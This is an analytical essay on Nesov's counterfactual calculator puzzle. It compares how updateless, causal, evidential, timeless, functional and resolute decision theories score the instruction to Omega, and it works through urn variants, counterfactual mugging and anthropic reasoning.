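Policies g and h both score 0.495 where the display reads "even". Where it reads "odd", h scores another 0.495, for a total of 0.99, and g scores 0.005. If the agent instead wrote "odd" on its own sheet after reading "even", it would score 0.50 by telling Omega to write "odd" and 0.01 by telling Omega to write "even". So h is the best policy, and an agent that reads "even" should write "even" and tell Omega to write "odd".

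Policy g has an even chance of passing the test in every world or in none, depending on a mathematical fact that the agent doesn't know. Policy h passes in 99% of worlds whatever that fact is. Only an agent extremely fond of risk would choose g, so there is no longer a tie to break and the earlier argument from risk aversion is hardly needed. Nesov had told the commenter who made that argument that attitudes to risk couldn't decide which answer was correct.

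### When "even" is the better instruction

The calculation extends easily to other numbers. Let p be the prior probability of Even and r the reliability of the calculator. Policy g puts "even" on every sheet, so it scores p. Policy h puts the displayed answer on every sheet, so it scores r. The agent should therefore instruct "odd" exactly when p is below r.

The "odd" worlds alone give the same rule. Among them, the instruction "odd" is correct with weight (1 − p) × r and the instruction "even" with weight p × (1 − r). The first product is larger exactly when p is less than r. (If p is below 1 − r, the agent should distrust an "even" display as well and write "odd" on its own sheet. The rule for the instruction doesn't change.)

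In Nesov's problem p is 0.5 and r is 0.99, so "odd" wins comfortably. But suppose the agent already had some excellent reason, before it pressed the last key, to put the probability of Even at 0.995. The display then reads "odd" in two kinds of world:

Even, with a faulty calculator: 0.995 × 0.01 = 0.00995

Odd, with a working calculator: 0.005 × 0.99 = 0.00495.

Even has about twice as much weight as Odd, so the best instruction is "even", which scores 0.995, compared with 0.99 for "odd". After reading "odd", the counterpart would still think Even about 67% likely, and it would also write "even" if Omega let it.

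So UDT doesn't tell the agent to copy the counterpart's display, and it doesn't tell it to contradict its own. The agent should have Omega write whatever answer is best for somebody who started from the prior and then read "odd". With a prior of 50% that answer matches the display, and with a prior of 99.5% it doesn't. The reason behind the 99.5% has to be something the agent learned before the calculator gave its reading, because only then does the counterpart have it too. (How an agent should arrive at a prior for a mathematical fact in the first place is a harder matter.)

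UDT's general rule also differs sharply from the weighing that produced a tie in the previous section. Under that weighing, an agent starts from its posterior after seeing "even" and then accounts for how many worlds the instruction reaches, so it compares p × r × (1 − r) with (1 − p) × (1 − r) × r. The calculator's reliability cancels out, which leaves p against 1 − p. That agent therefore switches to "even" once its prior p exceeds 50%, while the updateless agent switches only above 99%. At a prior of 60%, the updateless agent's policy passes in 99% of worlds, weighted by the prior, and the other agent's policy passes in 60%.

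### An objection from an urn

FAWS, a participant in the discussion, objected that this kind of analysis misapplies UDT. Both g and h are policies for an agent that has read "even" and hears Omega's question. FAWS argued that if the analysis treats that reading as fixed, it must also count it as evidence about Q and so give Even a probability above 50%.

FAWS illustrated the mistake with an urn. It may be an urn in which 90% of the balls are red or one in which 10% are, and both are equally likely. The agent draws a red ball and puts it back. It can now bet on the next ball being red too, gaining 1 if the colours match and losing 2 otherwise. The red ball raises the probability of the mostly red urn to 0.9, so the chance of another red ball is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the bet is worth

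0.82 × 1 − 0.18 × 2 = 0.46.

Someone who takes the red ball as given but doesn't update on it will put the chance of another red ball at 0.5. They will value the bet at 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so they will turn down a good bet. If refusing to update is a mistake here, why isn't it a mistake with the calculator?

Nesov replied that it matters which event the utility is summed over. Calculating the prior-weighted sum for the urn shows whether that choice changes the answer.

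The policy is "if the first ball is red, bet that the next one will be". It takes effect only where the first ball is red, and those worlds have a total prior probability of 0.5. Within that half, the mostly red urn followed by another red ball accounts for 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405, and the other urn followed by another red ball adds 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005. So the agent wins with probability 0.41 and loses with the remaining 0.09, which gives

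0.41 × 1 − 0.09 × 2 = 0.23.

Declining scores 0, so the updateless agent takes the bet, just as an updating agent does. The 0.23 is 0.46 multiplied by the 0.5 chance that the first ball is red. The first draw is part of the history of every world in which this bet wins or loses anything, so the sum accounts for it without any updating, as in Dai's urn. The −0.5 is the score of a different policy, "bet on red whatever the first ball was", which also places the bet when the first ball was another colour.

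In Nesov's problem, the instruction takes effect only in the worlds where the display reads "odd". In those worlds, Omega works out what the agent would have said after reading "even", but it would reach the same result whatever the parity of Q, so this imagined reading gives no information about that parity. The only real reading is "odd", so the weights are 0.495 for Odd and 0.005 for Even.

If we change the urn problem to match, the same arithmetic gives a result as uncomfortable as answering "odd". Suppose the agent draws red and must tell Omega how to bet on the next ball, but Omega will place the bet only in worlds where the first ball was *not* red. The urn and stakes are unchanged. The prior probability that the first ball is not red and the next one is red is 0.09, and the prior probability that neither is red is 0.41. Betting on red therefore scores 0.09 × 1 − 0.41 × 2 = −0.73,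 while betting against it scores 0.23. So an agent that has drawn red, and is 90% sure that it has the mostly red urn, should tell Omega to bet against red.

So 0.99 against 0.50 is the correct updateless score, and FAWS's urn doesn't show otherwise. But the objection does raise the question of why an agent should keep using the prior after getting better evidence, even if it accepts that h is the best policy by that prior. Nearly all of h's lead comes from the 0.495 assigned to worlds where Q is Odd. Q has only one parity, so an agent that has read "even" is 99% sure there are no such worlds.

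## How the answer depends on when Omega asks

"Odd" scores 0.99 and "even" scores 0.50 partly because Omega asks its question every time the display reads "even", including when that reading is wrong. If Omega asked on different occasions, "even" could become the better instruction, with the same calculator and the same prior of 50%.

Two policies are enough to compare most of the possible rules. An agent can impose its reading, by having Omega write the answer on its own display, or defer, by having Omega write the opposite answer, which is the one on the counterpart's display. Deferring scores 0.99 under every rule below, because each sheet then carries the answer its own calculator displayed. The score for imposing depends on whom Omega asks.

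### When being asked means being right

The participant nshepperd considered several rules that Omega might follow, judging each from before the agent uses the calculator. Under one rule, Omega asks only where the calculator is right. If Q is Even, it asks the agents that read "even" and writes on the sheets of those that read "odd". If Q is Odd, it does the reverse. Imposing then corrects every error and scores 1. An agent that knows this rule and is asked after reading "even" can be certain that Q is Even, so it can say so without hesitation.

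More generally, let c be the probability that Omega asks on the side where the calculator is right. An agent that imposes its reading puts the same answer on every sheet on both sides, and that answer is correct with probability c. So

score for imposing = c × 1 + (1 − c) × 0 = c.

Imposing beats deferring only if c is above 0.99, because the counterparts' calculators are right 99% of the time. Overruling them makes sense only if Omega's choice of whom to ask is a better guide to Q than the calculator.

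In Nesov's problem, c is 0.5 because Omega always asks on the "even" side, which is the right side if Q is Even and the wrong side if Q is Odd, and the two are equally likely under the prior.

Another participant, prase, mentioned the opposite extreme, in which Omega appears only to agents whose calculators are wrong. Imposing would then score 0, but an agent that knew this rule could score 1 by writing the opposite of its display on its own sheet and having Omega write that answer on the other. In general, reversing both sheets scores 1 − c, so it beats deferring only when c is below 0.01.

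### One visit among a hundred worlds

The rule intended in FAWS is different. In an example with 100 worlds where Q has the same parity, the calculator works in 99 and gives a faulty reading in one. Omega visits one of these worlds at random, asks its question, and writes the agent's instruction on the sheet in every world with the opposite reading.

If the agent imposes its reading, there's a 99% chance that Omega has visited a world where the reading is correct. The instruction then corrects the one bad sheet, and all 100 are correct. There's a 1% chance that Omega has visited the world with the faulty reading. The instruction then spoils the other 99 sheets, and none are correct. The average is 99 correct sheets. Deferring always gives exactly 99.

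FAWS turned this into a game with an urn containing 99 white balls and one black one, where the player wants white balls. The player must decide in advance whether to draw a ball and change all the balls of the other colour to match it. In a second version, a secret coin toss determines which colour scores, and 99 of the balls are that colour, so the player can't tell from the ball whether the draw has gone well, just as the agent can't tell from its display.

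This rule explains the equal products that FAWS found by starting from the 99% posterior, which are the correct comparison for a random visit, where c is 0.99. FAWS and Nesov argued at length over whether replacing the other sheets should score 99 or 50 out of 100, and each figure is right for its own rule. FAWS called it "ridiculously stupid" to replace every "odd" with "even" regardless of what the visited calculator showed. But in Nesov's problem Omega only asks agents that have read "even", so imposing one's reading means doing exactly that.

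After reading "even" and hearing the question, the agent is 99% sure of Even under both rules, so its beliefs about Q don't explain the difference. The difference comes from how likely Omega is to receive bad advice, which does the same damage under both rules. If Q is Odd, Nesov's Omega is certain to ask the one mistaken agent in the hundred, while a randomly visiting Omega has only a 1% chance of asking that agent.

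The exact tie also requires a prior of 50%. An agent that started at 60% for Even and faced random visits should instruct "even" whatever its display showed, which would give an average of about 99.2 correct sheets.

FAWS also considered an Omega that picks two worlds at random, visits one, and mentions the reading in the other, which happens to be different. This is equivalent to running the calculator twice and getting contradictory results. The agent's confidence in its own display falls to 50%, and FAWS suggested that the agent might as well toss a coin to fill in its own sheet. If Omega changes only the sheet in the second world, deferring gets exactly one of the two sheets right, while imposing gets both or neither, so they do equally well on average. If Omega changes the sheet in every world with the opposite reading, deferring gets 99% of the sheets right and imposing averages 50%.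 So the answer can depend on how many sheets Omega changes as well as whom it asks.

### Whether attitude to risk can decide

Under the random-visit rule, one policy guarantees 99 correct sheets, and the other risks all of them to get the hundredth right as well. FAWS preferred the guarantee. Nesov denied that attitudes to risk could determine the right answer to his problem. FAWS replied that he could know this only if one option was far ahead or the two were identical in every way anyone could care about. Nesov said that this was the case. The scores of 0.99 and 0.50 support him, since one option is far ahead.

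Risk can still matter under FAWS's rule, but only if the hundred worlds count together. If the calculator's errors come from quantum randomness, then on some interpretations of quantum mechanics every reading occurs in some branch of reality. An agent might care how many of its copies pass, and care more about the first few passes than the last few. If it values n correct sheets at the square root of n, deferring is worth about 9.95 and imposing 0.99 × 10 = 9.90, so it would defer. An agent that valued n correct sheets at n squared would impose.

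If only one of the hundred worlds is real, the agent takes a single test. It passes with 99% probability under either policy, so the tie in FAWS's problem holds even for a risk-averse agent.

Even if all hundred worlds count together, an agent under Nesov's rule would impose its reading only if it valued the hundredth correct sheet more than the first 99 combined.

### When each side fills in the other's sheet

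In a debate with FAWS, the commenter shokwave imagined that Enrico Fermi and John von Neumann had worked out the parity of Q long ago and locked the answer in a safe. An agent whose calculator shows "even" thinks its counterpart's calculator is probably wrong and wants to change the counterpart's answer to "even", while an agent whose calculator shows "odd" wants to change it to "odd". The answer in the safe is the same in both stories, so one of these agents must be replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. FAWS objected that this was a different counterfactual, but shokwave had kept the parity fixed and changed only the calculator's reading.

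The two corrections actually collide in the symmetric variant, which prase had at first taken to be Nesov's problem. Omega visits both sides, and what the agent says on each side determines the other side's sheet. The agent's own writing doesn't count on either side. Before knowing the reading, prase compared four things the agent might commit itself to telling Omega:

| What the agent tells Omega to write | Result | Score |
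|---|---|---|
| The reading on its own display | Every sheet contradicts its own calculator | 0.01 |
| The opposite of its own display | Every sheet matches its own calculator | 0.99 |
| "Even" on both sides | Correct only if Q is Even | 0.50 |
| "Odd" on both sides | Correct only if Q is Odd | 0.50 |

Nesov confirmed that these scores were correct for the variant. An agent that has read "even" should again say "odd", and saying "even" lowers its score more than in the original problem, where the agent at least controls the sheet on its own side. In the variant, an agent that trusts its own display on both sides causes the wrong answer to be written on almost every sheet.

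After Nesov explained that his Omega asks only on the "even" side, prase went through the four policies again, got 0.5 for all of them, and asked whether anything could raise the score. The second policy can, and so can the fourth, if the agent goes on copying the display onto its own sheet:

| What the agent tells Omega to write | prase: success if Even, if Odd | Nesov's rules: success if Even, if Odd | Score under Nesov's rules |
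|---|---|---|---|
| The reading on its own display | 0.99, 0.01 | 1, 0 | 0.50 |
| The opposite of its own display | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 |
| "Even" | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.50 |
| "Odd" | 0, 1 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 |

Omega asks only after an "even" reading, so the first and third policies are the same instruction, as are the second and fourth. The mistake in prase's table seems to be assuming that both sheets must have the same answer. prase explained the result by saying that being able to write "even" on the "even" side leads Omega to put "even" on the "odd" side. If that were so, the agent could do no better than 0.5. But the agent chooses the two answers separately, so it can write "even" on its own sheet and have Omega write "odd" on its counterpart's.

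### What Omega's arrival shows

In the Monty Hall problem, the same observation supports different conclusions depending on the rule that produced it. A contestant chooses one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host opens another door, revealing a goat, and offers to let the contestant switch to the remaining door.

If the host knows where the car is and always opens an unchosen door with a goat, switching wins two times in three. If the host opens one of the other doors at random and happens to reveal a goat, switching wins half the time. If the host makes the offer only to contestants who have already chosen the car, switching always loses. The contestant sees the same goat in each case, but the odds that switching wins depend on how likely the host was to reveal it if the car was behind the chosen door, compared with if the car was behind the other closed door.

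In the calculator problem, the useful place to ask this question is at the counterpart's sheet. Imagine somebody there who starts from the prior, sees "odd" on the display, and finds Omega about to write an instruction from an agent that read "even". The "odd" reading makes Odd 99 times as likely as Even. But Omega's arrival with that instruction is a second piece of evidence, whose strength depends on the rule:

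- Under Nesov's rule, Omega comes to every "odd" world whatever the parity of Q. Its arrival shows nothing, so the probability of Even stays at 1%. The same is true in prase's variant.
- Under FAWS's random-visit rule, Omega brings an instruction from an "even" agent 99% of the time if Q is Even and 1% of the time if Q is Odd. Its arrival exactly cancels the reading on the display, and the probability of Even is 50%.
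- If Omega asks only where the calculator is right, an instruction from an "even" agent can arrive only if Q is Even. The probability of Even is 100%.

The best instruction is whatever this imagined onlooker would write, which is "odd" in the first case, either answer in the second, and "even" in the third. The earlier rule was that Omega should write the best answer for somebody who started from the prior and then read "odd". This extends that rule, because such a person should also take into account that Omega has turned up.

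### When nobody has stated the rule

Several participants complained that the problem was underspecified, since so much depends on the rule. AlexMennen said that people disagreed about the premises of the problem rather than how to solve it, and that the premises had to be made clear first. According to wedrifid, the agent's reading is useless in the counterfactual because the agent doesn't know how Omega selected that counterfactual. Omega could have chosen one in which the reading was as useful as in the actual world, for instance by telling the agent so. Even shokwave, who thought the answer was "odd", wondered whether Omega had looked for a world with a faulty calculator, looked for an Odd world, or picked a world at random.

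One reply was that the agent can't refuse to answer just because it doesn't know Omega's motives. Even if Omega were holding a gun to its head and would fire in ten seconds, the agent must have some information and could give the best answer that information allows. The complaint then becomes that the agent needs a probability for each rule, and somebody has to specify them.

Suppose the agent initially considers it equally likely that Omega always describes the opposite reading and that Omega reports an independent run of the calculator. An independent run contradicts the agent's reading only 1.98% of the time, so if Omega describes the opposite reading, the agent should become about 98% sure that Omega always does so. It should also remain about 98% sure of its own answer, slightly less than before. A commenter worked through this example and got nearly the same figure. But this figure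 doesn't settle the instruction, because the agent still has to know when Omega asks and which sheets it changes.

Nesov agreed that the answer depends on how Omega decides to appear. But he said that since the problem didn't specify this, the agent should treat it as uncertain. He gave the example of an Omega that always appears when the agent reads "even", and that had pasta for breakfast. The agent should treat an unstated reason for Omega's visit like the pasta, as uncorrelated with Q.

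This is a sensible way to treat an unknown motive, but "uncorrelated with Q" is ambiguous. An Omega that picks a *world* at random also ignores Q, yet it usually asks an agent whose calculator is right, because most of the calculators are right. Nesov's answer requires the choice of which *side* to ask to be uncorrelated with Q. His example meets this requirement, since Omega appears after every "even" reading, and so do his clarifications of the problem. The complaint was therefore fair for a reader new to the puzzle, but it doesn't count against "odd" once the rule for when Omega asks is specified.

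A modest doubt about the rule would not change the answer either. Suppose the agent gives probability w to the rule that Omega asks only where the calculator is right, and 1 − w to Nesov's rule. In the worlds where the agent's instruction takes effect, Even has a weight of 0.005 under both rules, while Odd has a weight of 0.495 × (1 − w), because only Nesov's Omega would ask an agent with a mistaken "even" reading. "Even" becomes the better instruction once 1 − w falls below 1/99, so the agent would have to be about 99% sure that Omega asks only agents with a correct reading.

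## What each decision theory recommends

Judged by the prior, the instruction "odd" scores 0.99 and "even" scores 0.50. These scores apply only to an agent that judges by the prior. Under most decision theories, the agent should also use what it has learned, which here is that its own display reads "even". The participants seldom discussed theories other than UDT, so most of the verdicts below are this report's own, derived by applying each theory's definition to Nesov's setup.

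### An agent that cares only about its own sheet

According to Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, an agent should choose an option with the highest expected utility under both CDT and EDT, but the two theories use different probabilities to calculate it. EDT uses the probability of an outcome *given* that the agent takes the option. The simplest kind of CDT uses the probability that the outcome *would* result if the agent took the option.

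The standard case for separating the two is Newcomb's problem. A player can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box containing $1,000. The day before, a very reliable oracle predicted the choice, and the opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the oracle predicted that the player would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. If the player is 99% confident in the prediction, EDT gives

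one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

EDT recommends taking only the opaque box. CDT recommends taking both, because the player can no longer change what is in the opaque box, and taking both pays $1,000 more whatever it contains.

The calculator problem also involves a predictor, but it doesn't split the theories as Newcomb's problem does, at least for an agent that cares only about the sheet it actually hands in. That sheet says "even" and has a 99% chance of being correct. Telling Omega to write "odd" or "even" in the counterfactual world neither changes this chance nor provides any evidence about it, so each instruction has a utility of 0.99 under both theories. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction determined the contents of a box that the player is about to open, whereas Omega uses its prediction only in worlds where the display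 reads "odd", which the agent has ruled out.

Kment proposes a compromise between EDT and CDT. It weights EDT by the probability the agent assigns to facts beyond its influence determining its act, and CDT by the probability it assigns to their not doing so. Here EDT and CDT both give 0.99, so their weighted average is also 0.99.

For this agent, "whatever" is a perfectly good reply to Omega. It understands the question and has no stake in the answer.

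### Whether to care about a world that isn't actual

When prase asked why anyone should care about a sheet in a counterfactual world, Nesov pointed to counterfactual mugging. That comparison helps only if you agree that the agent should pay $100 after seeing tails, and there are reasonable arguments for refusing.

People who refuse think that the prize on heads is irrelevant once the coin has landed tails. They also deny that the case resembles Newcomb's problem, where a player who takes one box discovers that they were the sort of person who would, and finds a million dollars. Someone who refuses the mugger discovers that they had never been committed to paying, and keeps $100. If rationality is about winning, as people on LessWrong like to say, then refusing seems rational. The case for refusing feels even stronger when the agent stands to lose more. Few people who had lost the coin toss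 would let Omega cut off their hand on the grounds that Omega would have saved their life if they had won.

Supporters of paying reply that the agent should choose the best decision procedure now, before most of the coins it will ever face have been tossed. At this point, a procedure that pays has the higher expected value. An agent that accepts this but refuses to pay when a coin lands tails has changed its mind without learning anything it hadn't allowed for, because it had already considered that case and decided to pay.

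This reply works well for future muggings but is weaker when the mugger is already there and the coin landed before the agent had thought about the problem. Some supporters concede that an agent might reasonably refuse a few muggings before it settles on a better policy, but those few could include the only mugging the agent ever faces.

The calculator problem requires much less than this. The only reason to refuse is the $100, and instructing Omega is free. An agent that thinks other worlds probably don't matter still has a reason to answer carefully if there is some chance that they do. Suppose it values the counterpart's sheet at a small fraction w of its own. Under the prior, "odd" then beats "even" by w × (0.495 − 0.005), or 0.49w, with no loss elsewhere to offset the gain.

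But caring about the counterpart doesn't determine which probability the agent should use. If the agent starts from a 99% probability for Even, it gets the tie described earlier, however much it cares.

### When both readings occur

That choice of probability is easier to examine if the other worlds are real. Suppose the calculator's errors come from quantum randomness and every reading occurs in some branch of reality. The calculator is then right in 99% of the branches, and the agent wants as many branches as possible to end with a correct sheet.

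CDT still has no preference between the instructions if Omega predicts the agent without running a copy of it. The agent now cares about the "odd" branches, but its speech doesn't cause the prediction made there, which determines what Omega writes on the counterpart's sheet.

The agent's instruction matters under EDT because it is excellent evidence of what a reliable predictor has written in the other branches. As before, saying "odd" gets 99% of the sheets right whatever the parity of Q, while saying "even" gets all of them right if Q is even and none if Q is odd. So "odd" is worth 0.99, and "even" is worth the probability the agent gives to Even. EDT's recommendation therefore depends on what the agent has learned by reading "even".

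On one view, the agent should reason as if it were a copy picked at random. If Q is Even, 99% of the copies read "even", and if Q is Odd, only 1% do. Finding itself among the "even" readers therefore raises the probability of Even to 0.99, and the two instructions tie at 0.99. On the other view, the agent has learned only that *somebody* with its memories reads "even". That was certain to happen in some branch whether Q was Even or Odd, so the probability of Even stays at 0.5, and "odd" scores 0.99 against 0.50 for "even".

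Philosophers call this kind of evidence self-locating, because it concerns where the agent is in the world rather than what the world is like. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an agent handles such evidence by reasoning as if it were picked at random from all the observers in some reference class. The self-indication assumption (SIA) also makes a possible world more probable the more observers it contains in the agent's position. If the reference class includes every copy that uses the calculator, both assumptions give 0.99 here. SSA gives 0.5 only if the class is limited to copies with exactly the agent's experience.

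The 0.5 view has serious drawbacks. An agent that held it and cared only about its own sheet would have no reason to write "even" rather than "odd" after reading "even" on a calculator that is right 99% of the time. It could learn nothing from any instrument with quantum noise, since every possible reading occurs in some branch. An agent that held the 0.5 view but cared about all the branches would write "even" after reading "even", while still thinking the two parities equally likely, because doing so fills in 99% of the sheets correctly if Q is Even and spoils only 1% if Q is Odd.

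The tie at 0.99 is also somewhat unsatisfying, because any prior above 50% for Even would break it in favour of "even", and that policy does worse than "odd" unless the prior is above 99%.

The same trouble arises without any copies. Psy-Kosh, a LessWrong contributor, described a puzzle involving ten people and a coin. On heads one of them becomes a "decider", and on tails nine do. If the deciders say "yea", a charity receives $100 on heads and $1,000 on tails. If they say "nay", it receives $700 either way. Before the toss, "yea" is worth

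0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $550,

so everyone should plan to say "nay". But somebody who learns that they are a decider is now 90% sure of tails, and for them "yea" seems to be worth

0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $910.

If every decider reasons like this, they all say "yea" and the charity averages $550 instead of $700.

The ten people in Psy-Kosh's problem are separate human beings. For each of them, "I am a decider" is an ordinary fact, more likely on tails than on heads, and it would be odd to tell them not to learn from it, so the mistake must come after the updating. On tails, nine people make the decision together, yet each counts the whole $1,000 as the result of their own answer. If each decider takes a ninth of the responsibility on tails and all of it on heads, the weights for tails and heads become 0.9/9 and 0.1/1, which are equal, and "nay" is again the better answer.

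Dividing the responsibility also works for the calculator. If Q is Even, the instruction comes jointly from the 99% of copies that read "even", and if Q is Odd, it comes from the 1% that do. Dividing the agent's credences of 0.99 and 0.01 by those shares gives equal values, and the recommended answer is "odd". This seems the better repair because the agent still believes its calculator and corrects only how it counts its influence.

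### Choosing an output instead of an act

Two newer theories drop the idea that an agent chooses a single physical act. Soares and Fallenstein explain why in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, using a prisoner's dilemma between two identical, deterministic agents. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

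A CDT agent assumes there's some fixed probability p that the other agent will cooperate. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so it defects whatever p is. But the agents run the same algorithm on the same input, so either both cooperate and get 2 each, or both defect and get 1 each. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the agent should consider changing the output of its algorithm, which determines both acts, and should therefore cooperate.

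Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and its successor, functional decision theory, build on this idea. Under both theories, as under UDT, the algorithm's output after reading "even" also determines what Omega writes in the "odd" worlds of the calculator case. Under CDT, the agent has no such influence.

Will Sawin argued from symmetry that the agent should answer "odd". The agent and the counterpart are the same reasoner with equally reliable readings, so if either is entitled to overrule the other, both are. Nesov objected that the two sides aren't symmetric, because Omega consults only one of them. Unlike the two prisoners, the agent and the counterpart also have different inputs, so the agent's answer after seeing "even" doesn't determine what it would have answered after seeing "odd".

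Nesov's objection is correct. Sawin's argument applies to the variant in which each side dictates the other's sheet, where an agent that trusts its own display gets almost everything wrong. In Nesov's version, such an agent still scores 0.50. Judged by the prior, "odd" is still the better instruction, but for a different reason. An agent that relied on symmetry alone would have no argument for "odd" once it learned that only one side dictates an answer.

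The theories' recommendations depend mostly on whether they update. Timeless decision theory updates, so once the agent conditions on its display reading "even", the worlds where Omega uses the prediction have zero probability. The agent still controls what Omega would write in those worlds, but it has no reason to prefer one answer, which is also why timeless decision theory doesn't pay the mugger. If the agent instead cares about all branches and assigns Even a probability of 0.99, it gets the tie again.

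Functional decision theory is harder to classify. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent compare the possible outputs of its decision function for the input it has received. Their formula for CDT covers only worlds in which the agent made the observation, but their formula for functional decision theory has no such restriction. They add that they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy. Read literally, the theory doesn't update on "even", so it recommends "odd" for the same reason that UDT does, with the same scores. If the restriction were restored, the theory would give the same verdict as timeless decision theory.

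Omega's reliability matters less than one might think. Soares and Fallenstein point out that problems of this kind also arise with imperfect predictors, such as programmers who can tell with 90% accuracy whether their program will cooperate. Suppose Omega predicts the instruction correctly 90% of the time and otherwise writes the opposite. By the prior, the instruction "odd" then scores

0.495 + 0.9 × 0.495 + 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.941,

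and "even" scores 0.549. "Odd" stays ahead as long as Omega does better than chance.

To evaluate an output that its algorithm won't produce, the agent has to imagine a mathematical impossibility and decide what else would change with it. Soares and Fallenstein know of no satisfactory method for this. Every verdict in this section assumes that Omega's prediction changes with the agent's output while the parity of Q doesn't. That assumption is natural, but nobody has a general theory that implies it.

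### Keeping to a plan

An agent can also reach "odd" by asking what it would have planned, without any unusual view of what it controls. Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) defends resolute choice, in which an agent adopts the best available plan and carries it out, even if a later step no longer looks best on its own. In Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory (2010), the agent follows the strategy that was best by its initial credences, whether or not it ever adopted that strategy. The best plan by the agent's initial credences is to copy the display and instruct "odd", so both theories favour "odd".

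The usual objection is that a plan may have been the best one to adopt and still not be rational to carry out now. In Derek Parfit's hitchhiker case, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take them to the city only if he predicts that they'll pay him once they arrive. Before the journey, it's better to be a person who will pay, but once they reach the city the danger is over and paying is a pure loss. People who would keep the money accept that it was worth becoming a payer. They argue that this doesn't make paying rational, just as a fortune offered for believing a falsehood could make the belief worth acquiring without making it true.

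A resolute hitchhiker can reply that in the desert they would gladly have accepted some painful device to force them to pay. Being able to keep a commitment without the device achieves the same thing without the pain. Both sides agree on which kind of person survives. Their remaining dispute may be largely about words, namely whether to call the payment rational or an irrational act that comes from a disposition worth having.

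This objection has little force in the calculator problem, because the agent loses nothing by its current estimate when it carries out the plan. The instructions are equally good if it cares only about its own sheet, and also if it cares about the counterpart too and starts from a prior of 99%. The plan conflicts with the agent's current preferences only when the numbers change. At a prior of 60%, an agent that updates and cares about all branches values "even" at about 0.993 and "odd" at 0.99, so a resolute agent gives up about a third of a percentage point to keep to its plan.

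A more serious difficulty is that the agent never made a plan. It hears about Omega only after it has read "even", so it never knew Omega's rule without also knowing the reading. That is awkward for resolute choice, which requires a plan to stick to. Cohesive decision theory avoids the problem by appealing to initial credences, but it then has to specify what those credences include. An agent that forgets only its reading gets 0.99 for one instruction and 0.50 for the other. An agent that also forgets how reliable the calculator is, and treats the calculator as no better than a coin toss, gets 0.50 for both. Forgetting only the reading seems natural, but the theory needs a reason for forgetting nothing else.

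Even CDT favours "odd" if the agent hears about the game early enough. A CDT agent that can commit to an answer before pressing the last key will commit to "odd", because its commitment will cause Omega's later prediction. If Omega has already made its prediction, committing can't affect it, and the agent is indifferent again.

### The agent as Omega's simulation

CDT can also yield a preference without any commitment. Omega has to find out what the agent would say after reading "even", and it could do this by building an exact simulation of the agent, showing it a display that reads "even", asking it the question and writing down its answer. The simulation mustn't be able to tell what it is, or its answer would be a poor guide to the real agent's. So an agent that has read "even" and heard the question can't be sure that it's taking a test at all. It may be a simulation that Omega is running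 in a world where the real display reads "odd".

| True parity of Q | Real display | Who reads "even" and hears the question | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | "even" | The real agent | 0.495 |
| Even | "odd" | Omega's simulation | 0.005 |
| Odd | "odd" | Omega's simulation | 0.495 |
| Odd | "even" | The real agent | 0.005 |

Each kind of world contains exactly one agent with this experience, so SIA leaves the prior probabilities unchanged. The agent is as likely to be the simulation as the real test-taker, and its overall probability for Even is 0.5.

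The agent's instruction has an effect only if the agent is the simulation, since the real agent's instruction is never used. In that case the real display reads "odd", and "odd" is the correct answer with weight 0.495, against 0.005 for "even", so the agent should instruct "odd". What it writes on its own sheet has an effect only if it's the real agent. In that case the weights are 0.495 for "even" and 0.005 for "odd", so it should write "even". The agent has therefore reached the updateless policy by ordinary causal reasoning.

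SSA gives the same instruction. If the reference class includes the counterpart, each "odd" world contains two observers, only one of whom reads "even". This halves the weights for the simulation, to 0.2475 and 0.0025, and raises the probability of Even to about 66%, but the ratio between the weights is still 99 to 1.

The essay *CDT=EDT=UDT* places this reasoning in a more general framework, explaining that an agent that updates can act like an updateless one only if it can take in an observation and still doubt it. Its example is a version of Newcomb's problem with glass boxes. Omega simulates the agent facing a full large box, and fills the real one only if the simulated agent leaves the small box behind. An agent that trusts its eyes sees $1,000 in the large box and $100 in the small one, and has every reason to take both. An agent that thinks it may be the simulation isn't sure that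 there's money in the large box. Similarly, the agent in the calculator problem can accept that it has seen "even" while doubting that any real calculator displayed it.

Jessica Taylor's general result concerns decision problems in which the agent may face several situations, sees one observation at a time and remembers nothing earlier. As *CDT=EDT=UDT* summarises it, a CDT agent using SIA could follow any policy that is optimal by UDT's standard in such problems. Caspar Oesterheld found a similar result for EDT combined with SSA. The simulation version of the calculator problem fits Taylor's description, since the agent gets the "even" observation once, either in the test room or inside Omega.

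The converse doesn't hold, because a CDT agent with SIA can also settle on bad policies. Wei Dai illustrated this in a comment with a forgetful driver who passes two identical exits and can't remember whether one is already behind them. Leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2, so the best policy is to keep driving. But a driver who expects always to take the exit will conclude that they are at the first one. If they drove on, they would expect to leave at the second and get 0. So they take the first exit, just as they expected to.

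Nesov's problem has no such trap, because Omega needs only one answer and the agent's instruction doesn't depend on what another copy says. A small change would add one. If Omega ran two simulations and wrote "odd" only if both said "odd", an agent that expected the other simulation to say "even" would see no point in saying "odd".

The argument from simulation also assumes that the simulation cares about somebody else's sheet, which Nesov's problem doesn't guarantee. A selfish simulation that expects Omega to switch it off after the question gains nothing from either answer, so CDT favors neither.

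The other assumption is that Omega makes its prediction by running the agent. It might instead analyse the agent's program without executing it, or study many similar people. Then nobody in the "odd" worlds has the experience of reading "even", so the agent can be sure that it's in an "even" world, and CDT is indifferent again. This dependence on Omega's methods is a weakness, because Omega writes the same word on the same sheet whichever method it uses, and it's hard to see why the agent should care about the sheet in one case and not the other. UDT requires only that the prediction is accurate.

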